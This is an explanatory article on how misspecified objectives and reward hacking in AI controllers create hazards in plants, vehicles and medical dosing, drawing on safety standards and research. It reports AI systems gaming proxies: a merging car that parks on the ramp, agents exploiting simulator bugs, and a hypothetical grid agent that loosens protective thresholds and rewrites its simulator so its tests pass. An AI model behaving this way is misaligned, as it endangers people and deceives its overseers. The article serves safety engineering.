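# Hazards from misspecified AI objectives in safety-critical industry, and how standards-based assurance deals with them

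## What is a misspecified objective, and what counts as a hazard?

An AI system that controls physical equipment usually has an objective, a quantity it is designed to maximise or minimise, such as tonnes produced per hour or minutes lost in traffic. The objective is misspecified if, as written, it differs from the outcome that the designers and the people the system affects want. In a chemical plant, vehicle, factory machine or hospital device, a misspecified objective can lead to injuries even when every sensor, valve and processor works as designed.

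AI researchers and safety engineers both work on misspecified objectives, but they use different words for much the same things. AI researchers mostly treat the problem as one of rewards, while safety engineers treat it as one of specifications. Safety engineers were dealing with badly specified control systems long before any of those systems learned from data.

### Objectives, rewards and costs

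A policy is a rule that links each situation a system can observe to an action. Engineers call what AI researchers call a policy a controller, as Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, a tutorial for both fields. A thermostat, for example, has a simple policy of turning the heat on below 19 degrees and off above 21.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compares policies using a performance metric $J$, which gives each policy $\pi$ a number. Policy A is better than policy B if $J(\pi_A) > J(\pi_B)$. Each run of the system produces a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and each trajectory gets a score $G(\tau)$. $J(\pi)$ is normally the average score expected from following $\pi$.

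Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error against such a score. After each step the system receives a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that the total grows:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $R$ is the reward function, which somebody has to write. A different $R$ will usually rank the policies differently and so produce different behaviour. Better algorithms do not remove this dependence on $R$. Knox and colleagues remark that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the metric it optimises.

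An objective can be misspecified in a system that involves no machine learning. Control engineers generally minimise a cost, whereas reinforcement learning maximises a reward, but the two are equivalent if the reward at each step is the negative of the cost. The policy with the lowest total cost is then also the policy with the highest total reward. The linear quadratic regulator, a standard method in control theory, minimises a weighted sum of two penalties, one for straying from the target and one for the effort of the control action. The designer chooses the weights, and a bad choice misspecifies the objective.

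Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* that planning engineers tend to state costs in real resources such as time or energy, while reinforcement learning designers often tune a reward until the behaviour looks right. Those designers also tend to add a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Georgiev and colleagues work out when the two formulations are equivalent and identify conditions in which discounting makes a system fail to reach its goal. The discount factor is therefore a part of the objective that can itself be misspecified.

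### Proxies and reward hacking

People can rarely write down exactly what they want from a machine. According to Knox and colleagues, a driving objective would have to cover progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. All of these have to be combined into one number. In practice, according to *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), designers instead use a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the outcome they want and is easier to measure or optimise.

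Pan and colleagues sort the resulting errors into three types, which they illustrate with road traffic:

- **Misweighting.** The proxy has the right ingredients in the wrong proportions. A city wants short commutes and gentle acceleration, and the proxy penalises acceleration too lightly.
- **Ontological error.** The proxy uses a different measure for the same idea, such as average vehicle speed in place of average commute time.
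- **Scope error.** The proxy covers too little of the world. The city monitors only its highways, and the congestion moves to local streets.

Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on the objective as written but fails at the intended task. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, gives an industrial example in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). The designers of an autonomous truck want it to detect people nearby, so they reward each successful detection. The truck may then learn to seek people out to get more rewards.

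A working sign of reward hacking comes from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). Write $\hat{J}$ for the proxy score and $J$ for task performance as somebody assesses it independently. Trouble shows when one more step of training gives

$$\hat{J}(\pi_{t+1}) > \hat{J}(\pi_t) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi_{t+1}) < J(\pi_t)$$

so that the score goes up and the work gets worse. The test misses some cases. An exploit can be there from the first day of training, or it can raise the score and leave the quality of the work where it was. It also depends on having an independent measure of the task, and a designer who had a good one might not have needed the proxy.

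A flawed proxy does not guarantee a bad result. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) discusses a formal definition under which a proxy is "hackable" if, for at least one pair of policies, it ranks the truly worse one higher. Most practical proxies probably meet that condition, but this does not determine whether training produces a harmful, mediocre or good policy, which is what matters for safety.

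### Harm, hazard and safety functions

Safety engineers start with what could go wrong. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. No system has zero risk, so engineers call a system safe when its risk is below the tolerable risk, which is the level that society accepts in a given setting.

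The word "hazard" has two common senses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide on safety terms, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", which could describe a tank of chlorine. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) uses a narrower sense, in which a hazard is a system state or set of conditions that will lead to an accident under worst-case conditions in the surroundings. The narrower sense suits controllers better, because a controller can move a plant into or out of a state, while the chlorine is present whatever the controller does. In this sense, a truck travelling too fast to stop within the visible stretch of road is in a hazardous state even if nobody steps into the road.

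Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly, unlike passive protection such as a thick wall. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the field's basic standard, IEC 61508, and its introductory guide uses an electric motor as an example (IEC, 2004). A sensor that cuts the power before the windings overheat is functional safety, but insulation that withstands the heat is not, because it protects the motor passively.

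The sensor and its circuit perform a safety function, an action that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. The same guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Hazard analysis establishes that if anyone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. Risk assessment establishes how reliably this must happen, which IEC 61508 grades in four safety integrity levels. Together, these make up a safety requirement.

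### An invented reactor

The following example applies both vocabularies to a hypothetical plant, using invented figures. A chemical reactor runs 8,000 hours a year, and an AI controller chooses between two settings.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per hour | €1,000 | €1,200 |
| Excursions per year | 0.02 | 0.4 |

An excursion is a rise in pressure high enough that the automatic shutdown must act. The shutdown is the plant's safety function, and each excursion is a demand on it. It fails on 0.5% of demands, and when it fails, the vessel ruptures. The plant's owners and regulator will tolerate at most 0.0005 ruptures a year.

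The shutdown is idle nearly all the time. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), classes a safety function as "low demand" if it has to act no more than once a year. Engineers rate such functions by their probability of failing when needed, which is 0.005 here.

Suppose the controller's objective is only to maximize earnings. That objective is a proxy, because the owners also want the plant to stay intact.

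### A failure with nothing broken

Safety engineers divide failures into two kinds. Random hardware failures come from wear and degradation, such as when a relay sticks or a seal cracks. Engineers with enough records can estimate the rate of these failures, but not when a particular part will fail. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, describes a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" (*systematic failure*, 2014). Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation removes it. An overview of the standard, IEC (2022), lists incorrect specification first among its examples of systematic causes, ahead of software errors and human error.

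A wrong objective is a systematic fault. A reactor controller will favour setting B whenever B scores higher on its objective. Replacing the controller with another that has the same objective doesn't help, and a backup copy would make the same choice. The preference for B lasts until somebody rewrites the objective or removes B from the available settings.

IEC's examples fit misspecified objectives imperfectly because they concern systems that carry out safety functions, and a controller that optimises earnings may not be one. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 has a closer term, "insufficiency of specification", for a specification that permits or causes hazardous behaviour without any fault.

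The gap between specification and intent is also much older than AI. IET describes a functional safety specification as "a set of proxy requirements of the human's intent". Its example is the rule that a vehicle shall not pass a red light, which becomes ambiguous when the signal breaks or a police officer waves traffic through. O'Reilly's *Control*, a chapter of the accident casebook *What Went Wrong?*, describes a plant whose firefighting water came from a supply with normally high pressure. A low-pressure alarm was meant to warn staff to bring in another source. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but pressure trapped in the pipe kept the reading up and the alarm stayed silent. The alarm correctly measured the pressure the designers had specified, but they had wanted to know whether water was available.

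This is why engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks a system against its specification ("have we built it right?"), and validation checks that the specified system meets the real need ("have we built the right thing?"). The water alarm would have passed verification, and so would a reactor controller that maximises earnings, if that is what its specification requires. The specification of a learned component can be hard even to find because, as the National Academies point out, it consists of a set of training examples. In reinforcement learning, the reward function provides much of the specification.

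### Other routes to the same accident

Investigators cannot identify the error from a ruptured vessel alone, because at least four other causes could produce the same damage, and each calls for a different repair.

| Cause | In the reactor | Typical repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | The controller has accurate readings and picks B because B earns more | Rewrite the objective or forbid the setting |
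| Perception error | A learned model misjudges the state of the vessel from sound sensor data | A better model, or a second kind of sensor |
| Hardware fault | A pressure gauge sticks or a valve jams | Maintenance and spare channels |
| Unfamiliar conditions | A new feedstock reacts in ways absent from the training data | More data, or a handover to operators |
| Cyberattack | An intruder alters the readings or the settings | Security measures |

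The basic standard, IEC 61508, does not cover the last row, because it excludes precautions against unauthorised people. The row on unfamiliar conditions is the easiest to confuse with a wrong objective, because of a problem researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In these cases the reward function may be sound, but the system has learned to pursue something that was correlated with reward during training and is not in a new setting.

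A rough test is to imagine the accident with perfect sensing, sound hardware, familiar conditions and no intruder. If the vessel would still rupture at the same rate, the specification is the likely cause. Real accidents often have several causes, so the test will not always give a clear answer.

### How often the specification is to blame

The best-known figures come from *Out of control* (2003), a booklet by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE. It covers 34 incidents involving control systems, on chemical and petroleum plant and on machinery, and classifies the primary cause of each by the stage of the system's life at which the error arose. The counts below are calculated from the percentages.

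| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Specification is the largest group, twice the size of the next. Together, specification, design and installation account for 22 of the 34 incidents, so roughly two thirds of the failures were already in the systems when they entered service.

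Safety engineers often quote the 44% figure, but it is weak statistical evidence. It comes from only 34 incidents, so even if they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. They were probably not a random sample, since HSE published the booklet to show that such failures were preventable. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, a trade report from the time of the second edition, the booklet summarises 22 of the cases only briefly. The analysis dates from 1995, and HSE left it unchanged in the 2003 edition because it judged that the findings still held despite advances in the technology.

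In this sample of 34 cases from conventional plants, where engineers wrote out the required behaviour by hand, the most common primary cause was that they had asked for the wrong thing or left something out. None of the cases is evidence about AI, and "inadequate specification" covers many errors besides a badly chosen objective, such as a safety function that nobody thought to ask for.

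## How does optimisation turn a gap in the objective into a dangerous state?

When an objective differs from what people want, it gives some states of the plant too high a score. An optimiser chooses by score alone, so it tends to favour those states. If one of them is hazardous, such as a vessel running too close to its pressure limit, the controller will hold the plant there for as long as the score stays high.

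Optimisation can turn a gap in the objective into a dangerous state only if the controller has the power to act. Drawing on 45 years in process automation, Koelemij (2026) argues in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that risk depends more on what an AI is allowed to change in the plant than on how capable it is. An operator can refuse bad advice, but a controller sets the temperature without anyone's approval. Capability still matters, because a weak optimiser may never find the dangerous state that a strong one settles in.

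### Four kinds of gap

The three types of error that Pan and colleagues illustrated with traffic (a wrong weight, a wrong measure of the right thing, and too narrow a scope) all occur in industry. A useful fourth type is the omitted term, where the objective leaves out something people care about. Pan and colleagues have no separate category for omissions. One of their test objectives, for managing a simulated epidemic, ignored the political cost of restrictions, and they classed it as a wrong measure even though it included no measure of that cost.

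| Gap | Industrial instance | What the optimiser may do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | A reactor controller loses €1 million of score per excursion, but the owners would give up far more to avoid one | Accept more excursions in return for more output |
| Wrong measure | A power-grid agent's score counts outages, as a measure of reliable supply | Loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns |
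| Narrow scope | A distillation column's controller counts only the column's own energy use | Send hotter liquid on to a storage tank |
| Omitted term | A press controller counts parts per hour and nothing else | Shorten the pause in which a worker clears the press |

All four instances are hypothetical. The grid agent comes from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), which describes an AI that maintains a utility's software. Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. Loosening the thresholds therefore reduces the number of outages but exposes the grid to a catastrophic blackout.

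The categories overlap, since omitting a term is the same as giving it a weight of zero, but they are worth separating because the repairs differ. An engineer can fix a wrong weight by changing a number, whereas somebody has to notice that a term is missing before anyone can add it.

### The price of an excursion

In the reactor example, an objective that counts only earnings always favours setting B. The obvious repair is to subtract a penalty $K$ for each excursion. Over 8,000 running hours, the yearly scores in euros are then

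$$\text{Score}_A = 8{,}000{,}000 - 0.02K \qquad \text{Score}_B = 9{,}600{,}000 - 0.4K$$

| Penalty per excursion | Score of A | Score of B | Controller picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €8.00 million | €9.60 million | B |
| €1 million | €7.98 million | €9.20 million | B |
| €5 million | €7.90 million | €7.60 million | A |

A penalty of €1 million sounds severe, but at setting B it costs only €400,000 in an average year, against €1.6 million of extra profit. The controller picks B, where the vessel would rupture four times as often as the owners and regulator will tolerate. The two settings tie when the penalty on the extra excursions equals the extra profit:

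$$K^* = \frac{1{,}600{,}000}{0.4 - 0.02} \approx €4.2 \text{ million}$$

Choosing $K$ also sets a price on ruptures. One excursion in 200 ends in a rupture, so a penalty of €1 million per excursion implies a price of €200 million per rupture, and the break-even penalty implies about €840 million. An engineer who tunes $K$ until the behaviour looks right may never calculate the implied price.

A penalty of €5 million keeps the controller on A only if the product's price does not rise too far. If a price rise increases earnings at both settings by a quarter, A scores €9.9 million and B scores €10.0 million, so the controller switches to B, although the vessel and the chemistry have not changed. For any finite $K$, the controller will switch to B despite the extra excursions if profits are high enough.

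The figure of €4.2 million also depends on there being only two settings. Suppose the controller has a dial $x$ that runs from A at 0 to B at 1. Extra profit rises in proportion to $x$, while excursions rise exponentially, from 0.02 a year to 0.4. In millions of euros, the score is $8 + 1.6x - K \times 0.02 \times 20^x$. Setting its derivative to zero gives the excursion rate at which the dial comes to rest:

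$$e = \frac{1.6}{K \ln 20}$$

A penalty of €4.3 million is enough to keep a two-setting controller on A. With the dial, the same penalty results in about 0.12 excursions a year, above the 0.1 that the tolerable rupture rate allows. The excursion rate is also proportional to the extra profit available, so doubling that profit doubles the rate.

Putting a price on risk can be reasonable, and every safety budget does so implicitly. But this controller trades risk against earnings again whenever market prices change, and nobody has to approve the result. The limit of 0.0005 ruptures a year does not depend on how much the plant earns. Engineers can write such a limit as a hard constraint, although hard constraints have their own difficulties.

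### Why optimisers settle near limits

Many process plants already use model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller uses a model of the plant to predict the effects of its next moves, then picks the moves that best meet an objective within a set of constraints. According to the control engineering book *Advanced Control Unleashed*, optimisation is often as simple as maximising or minimising a flow. In *Economic MPC Control of Ethylene Oxide Production*, a worked example from the software company MathWorks, the primary objective is to maximise production of ethylene oxide, a toxic and flammable gas.

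If more feed always means more profit, the optimiser will keep adding feed until it reaches a constraint. *Reference Management for Steady-State Transitions under Constrained Model Predictive Control* (Lam, 2005) describes the economic optimum of a continuous process as typically lying where constraints intersect. Suppliers such as the engineering company ABB present operating near constraints as an advantage, because steadier control allows set points, the target values a controller holds, to move closer to performance boundaries, which raises throughput and profit. *Economic Optimization in MPC* (Amrit, 2008) explains that larger fluctuations force a plant to run, on average, further from its optimum to stay within its constraints.

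The argument is sound for ordinary fluctuations. Suppose, with invented figures, that a vessel's written limit is 10 bar. Human operators keep the average pressure at 9.1 bar, with a standard deviation of 0.3 bar. A new controller cuts the standard deviation to 0.1 bar and raises the average to 9.7 bar. Both averages are three standard deviations below the limit, so if the pressure is normally distributed in both cases, it spends the same small share of time above the limit.

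Now a cooling pump slows down and raises the pressure by 0.5 bar. The average would rise to 9.6 bar under the operators, but it rises to 10.2 bar under the controller. The operators' 0.9 bar margin had allowed for slow pumps, drifting gauges and odd batches of feedstock as well as day-to-day variation. Nobody had written that down, because nobody had asked the operators to justify running below the limit. The controller's designers set 10 bar as a constraint, and the margin below it appeared in the objective only as lost profit.

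Some of that distance may have been waste, because operators sometimes tighten a limit to get through a disturbance and then forget to relax it. The objective does not distinguish these forgotten restrictions from useful margins, so the optimiser removes both.

A plant's loss of safety margin can be hard to see as it happens. Koelemij warns of small changes that are each plausible but together bring the plant closer to hazardous operation. His main concern is an attacker who manipulates the AI, but he also includes objectives that conflict with safe operation. An optimiser with an incomplete objective can produce the same drift without an attacker.

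### What the theory of proxy failure proves

Researchers have tried to establish when a proxy is safe to optimise, however the search proceeds. The formal definition of a hackable proxy comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. With $J$ for true performance and $\hat{J}$ for the proxy score, as before, the set of available policies must contain two, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

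$$\hat{J}(\pi) < \hat{J}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi) > J(\pi')$$

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their main theorem applies when a controller chooses from a continuous range of policies (formally, a set that contains an open set). A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two objectives gives all policies the same value. Restricting the choice to policies that score well on the proxy does not avoid this result, because those policies also form a continuous range.

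The proof relies on total reward being a weighted sum. A policy determines how often each state is visited and each action is taken, and the reward function assigns a weight to each of these frequencies. The proxy assigns different weights to the same frequencies. If the frequencies can vary freely and the two sets of weights rank policies differently, some change of behaviour always raises one total and lowers the other.

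Suppose the owners' true penalty for the reactor is €10 million per excursion and the controller's is €9 million. If A and B are the only settings, A is better under both penalties. But if there is a third setting that is not a blend of A and B, and the controller can divide its hours among the three in any proportion, the two penalties will rank some pair of schedules in opposite orders. The definition applies equally whether those schedules differ in value by a few euros or a few million.

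The result is more encouraging for a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that if at least two policies in the set behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true objective and still distinguishes between some policies. A plant controller that may only choose among a dozen approved recipes has a finite set of this kind. In the two-setting reactor, any penalty above €4.2 million gives an unhackable proxy as long as the owners prefer A. Engineers still have to know the true ranking of the recipes to check a proxy, which is feasible for a dozen recipes but not for a valve that can take any position at any moment.

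Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", since their definition counts every misranked pair, including pairs that training would never reach. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition in 2024, which appears in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). It counts a proxy that correlates with the true objective as hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true objective than a chosen reference policy. This suits an existing plant better, because the reference can be the way operators run it today. If the reactor now runs on A, and the owners consider B worse, an objective with a penalty of €1 million counts as hackable.

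The central result on omitted terms comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). The paper describes the world by a list of attributes, each of which people want more of. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another, and each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall. The proxy covers only some of the attributes. The paper proves that if optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the optimiser could give up a little of it to gain more of an attribute the proxy includes.

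They also worked out when this makes people worse off without limit. Loosely, any state reached by pushing the world far enough in one direction must be either impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall low enough, and the optimiser must continue until it has maximised the proxy.

The condition about floors matters most for a real plant. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth gives an example in which "the lower bound rescues us". People value the sum of two goods, $x$ and $y$. Neither good can fall below zero, and resources limit them to $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. An optimiser that maximises only $x$ ends near $x = 4.25$ and $y = 0$, a total of 4.25. People are better off if they started with 2 of each good, a total of 4, but worse off if they started with 3 of each, a total of 6.

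Neth proposes a different condition for harm, which he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute omitted from the proxy is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's state. Fully optimising the proxy then leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. A vessel's pressure margin could easily satisfy this condition, because a plant with no margin is worse than today's plant however much it earns.

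Neither version shows that a particular controller will cause an accident. Both describe where optimisation ends but not how long it takes, and both assume the optimiser can reach any feasible state. A reactor controller that can only switch between A and B cannot reduce the margin further than B does, or thin the vessel's walls to save money. The theorems are more useful as a prompt for engineers to list what the objective leaves out, find the worst value of each item that the controller's permitted actions could produce, and ask whether the plant would be acceptable in that state.

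Including all the right attributes in a proxy objective does not remove the problem, because the proxy can still trade them off at the wrong rates. Optimising such a proxy does lead to an efficient state, meaning one in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. But Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that, when the set of possible states is bounded, some such proxy leads to the efficient state people like least.

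In a separate model, Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches and four possible states. The agent's objective agrees with people's values on three of the states but gives its highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide. They say they have shown only that such proxy objectives exist, not how often training produces them.

Marklund and colleagues make stronger assumptions and reach a stronger conclusion. They argue that an objective that is safe for an extremely capable optimiser would have to contain an impractical amount of information about what people want, and they prove that a suitably limited optimiser can still do some good with a crude objective. They assume that random or ignorant behaviour is harmless. This is reasonable for one of their examples, an untrained robot that falls over and lies on the floor, but not for a chemical reactor, where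 random valve movements can be dangerous from the start.

### Errors in the simulator

At setting B, if excursions strike at random, about two years in three pass without one. A controller learning on the real plant could therefore run for a long time before it met the event that the penalty concerns, and nobody would want it to learn by causing excursions. Developers instead train such controllers largely in simulators, and the controller then optimises the simulated score:

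$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = J_{\text{real}}(\pi) + \varepsilon(\pi)$$

Both scores use the same objective, and $\varepsilon(\pi)$ is the simulator's error for policy $\pi$. Training raises the sum regardless of whether the gain comes from better control or from an error that inflates the score.

Suppose the penalty is €5 million, high enough to keep the controller on A if the simulator is accurate. But the simulator underestimates excursions at setting B by a factor of ten, giving 0.04 a year instead of 0.4. B then scores €9.4 million in simulation against €7.9 million for A, and the controller learns to pick B. A correct simulator with a penalty of only €500,000 for excursions at B would have given the same scores.

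Simulator errors can mislead an optimiser even if they are unbiased. Suppose a thousand policies would perform equally well in the real plant, but the simulator's estimate for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of €100,000. The top-scoring policy will look, on average, about €320,000 better than it is, because the optimiser picks the policy with the most favourable error. Searching more policies makes this overestimate larger. Simulators are also likely to be least accurate near accidents, because engineers fit them mostly to data from normal operation.

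Agents have exploited simulator faults in practice, although the clearest cases come from games and simple simulated robots. In one game used by Pan and colleagues, the objective rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting. Some agents scored highly by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation kept running. Skalse and colleagues cite a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel, beating earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. In the hypothetical grid example, the agent goes further and rewrites the simulator so that its own code keeps passing the tests.

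The rough test for a wrong objective, which is to imagine the accident with everything else in order, does not distinguish a bad objective from a bad simulator. Engineers can tell them apart by applying the objective to records from the real plant. If the penalty is €5 million, B scores below A on real data, so the objective was adequate and the fault was in the simulator. If the penalty is €1 million, B still scores higher, so the objective itself is wrong. At 0.4 excursions a year, however, engineers would need years of records to measure the excursion rate well enough to be sure.

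## What have experiments and reviews of published designs found?

Researchers who study misspecified objectives in simulation usually write two objectives for the same task. They train a system on one, the proxy, and use the other, the true objective, to grade the result. They can also change the proxy while keeping the physics, sensors and training algorithm fixed, so they can trace a change in behaviour to the objective. Engineers at a working plant can seldom grade a system this way or change its objective while keeping everything else fixed.

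These experiments are limited because the researchers usually plant the errors themselves. If five of nine planted errors cause harm, then plausible-looking mistakes can be harmful, but the ratio does not measure how often engineers make such mistakes or how often those mistakes cause harm in practice.

### Nine planted errors

In 2022, Pan and colleagues trained agents on faulty objectives in simulators of road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, and an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river. For each objective, they varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000 to see how more capable agents behaved.

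| Setting | Error in the objective | True performance fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too lightly | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too lightly | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives too little weight to health | No | No |
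| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Plane game | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Plane game | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In the best-known case, average speed replaced commute time as the objective. An AI-controlled car had to join a highway from a ramp, among cars that followed a standard model of human driving. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, but larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp and leave it there.

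A hypothetical example shows why stopping scores better. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 100 km/h. If another car merges and slows all 21 to 90 km/h, the average speed is 90 km/h. If it stops on the ramp instead, the other 20 continue at 100 km/h and the average across all 21 cars is about 95 km/h, even though the stopped car's passenger never arrives.

In four of the five harmful cases, the behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size. A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have seen acceptable merging and had little reason to expect the change.

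Finer control and longer training also lowered true performance, as larger networks had. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent control acceleration more finely, its proxy score stayed about the same but its true performance fell. In the plane game whose objective gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training eventually lowered true performance, although the table counts that objective as harmless. These results suggest that a more precise valve or a longer training run in a plant could expose an error in the objective that had previously done no damage.

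In the insulin test, the "true" objective was the patient's expected cost. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar more than smaller ones did, but they used more insulin, and at $0.32 a unit the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits avoided, at $1,350 each. Pan and colleagues therefore counted the larger networks as a failure, though a safety engineer would probably prefer them.

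In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reversed the roles, using a proxy that prioritized saving money on insulin and making the patient's health the true objective. They also reran the traffic and epidemic simulators, and compared each trained agent with a reference policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. The scores below measure performance on the true objective. Each is the median of five training runs, and scores closer to zero are better.

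| Setting | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| Epidemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −2.7 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |

The last column shows that the agents were not simply bad at learning. In all three simulators, agents trained on the true objective beat the reference policy, while agents trained on the proxy did far worse than it.

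The insulin agents also show how a hazard can build up from small errors. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy that chose doses close to the reference policy's but was somewhat more likely to give slightly less insulin. Over time, the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. A monitor that compared each dose with normal practice could have missed the problem.

Checking that a proxy has tracked the true objective in the past is not enough either. Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even where the two had a strong positive correlation. They also tested several automatic detectors, which compared each agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. Every detector did little better than chance on at least one of five tasks.

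Laidlaw and colleagues prevented most of the damage in their tests by penalising agents for visiting states that the reference policy rarely visits. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) trained agents against the worst true objective consistent with the proxy. Their agents had better worst-case scores in five test environments. The mathematical guarantees for both methods apply only to policies that stay within states the reference policy visits, and for a well-run plant those states include few accidents.

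### Driving objectives that favour a crash

In 2021, Knox and colleagues found unintentional errors in published objectives for autonomous driving. They reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to the task and examined ten in detail, with help from the papers' authors. For nine of the ten, they could calculate how the objective would score a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes, and how it would score a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine objectives gave the crash a higher score.

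To test how much risk an objective accepts, Knox and colleagues added a trip that reaches its destination safely. They then looked for the probability of success, $p$, at which driving and staying parked have equal scores:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose an invented objective gives 10 points per kilometre and deducts 250 for a crash. A successful 10 km trip scores 100, staying parked scores 0, and a crash halfway scores 50 − 250 = −200. Setting $0 = 100p - 200(1-p)$ gives $p = 2/3$, or two successful trips for every crash. The distance driven per crash is then

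$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times 10 \text{ km} = 25 \text{ km}$$

where the 0.5 is the half trip before the collision. This objective favours driving over parking as long as the car crashes less than once every 25 km. To demand a million kilometres per crash, the penalty would have to be 10 million points. With a penalty of only 40 points, the crash itself would score +10, so the objective would favour driving even if a crash were certain. Seven of the nine published objectives had this flaw.

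Knox and colleagues compared the results with rough estimates of how often American drivers crash. Even under the strictest of the nine objectives, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- to 17-year-old would have been acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing video game and was never meant to ensure real-world safety.

The two calculations belong to a list of eight checks that a designer can apply to any objective. An objective that fails any of the first four has a definite problem, while failing any of the last four is a reason to investigate.

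| Check | What to look for | Finding or example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Points for a way of driving, in place of an outcome | 13 of 19 papers |
| Mismatched preferences | A higher score for a trip that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 scored a crash above parking |
| Undesired risk tolerance | Acceptance of more crashes than people would accept | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that the score encourages | A racing car that kept to the centre of the track |
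| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters but has no term | Passenger comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same outcome | Collisions and repair costs both count damage to the car |
| Trial-and-error design | Tuning the objective until the trained system behaves well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | No full account of the objective, discount factor, time step and ending conditions | 9 of 10 papers |

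Reward shaping means giving extra points for behaviour that should help the system learn. For example, the reward function in one paper penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

Knox and colleagues may have seen no catastrophic loopholes because designers working by trial and error would have noticed them and adjusted the objective. But the designers adjusted it to fit the conditions and length of training they tried. Nobody knows how a system trained on the same objective would behave after longer training or on different roads.

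Knox and colleagues accept that a large crash penalty can teach a system early in training never to move, which a researcher could cite to defend a small one. They recommend fixing the true penalty at a realistic level, then training with a smaller penalty that rises to the true value as the driving improves.

More recent reviews suggest that the design habits have persisted. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers work in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and criticises that work for still relying on poorly shaped rewards and a narrow range of handcrafted variants. According to *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), most published driving objectives still combine their terms into one number. Both observations are less specific than the crash calculation, and a single number can be adequate if the terms are weighted correctly.

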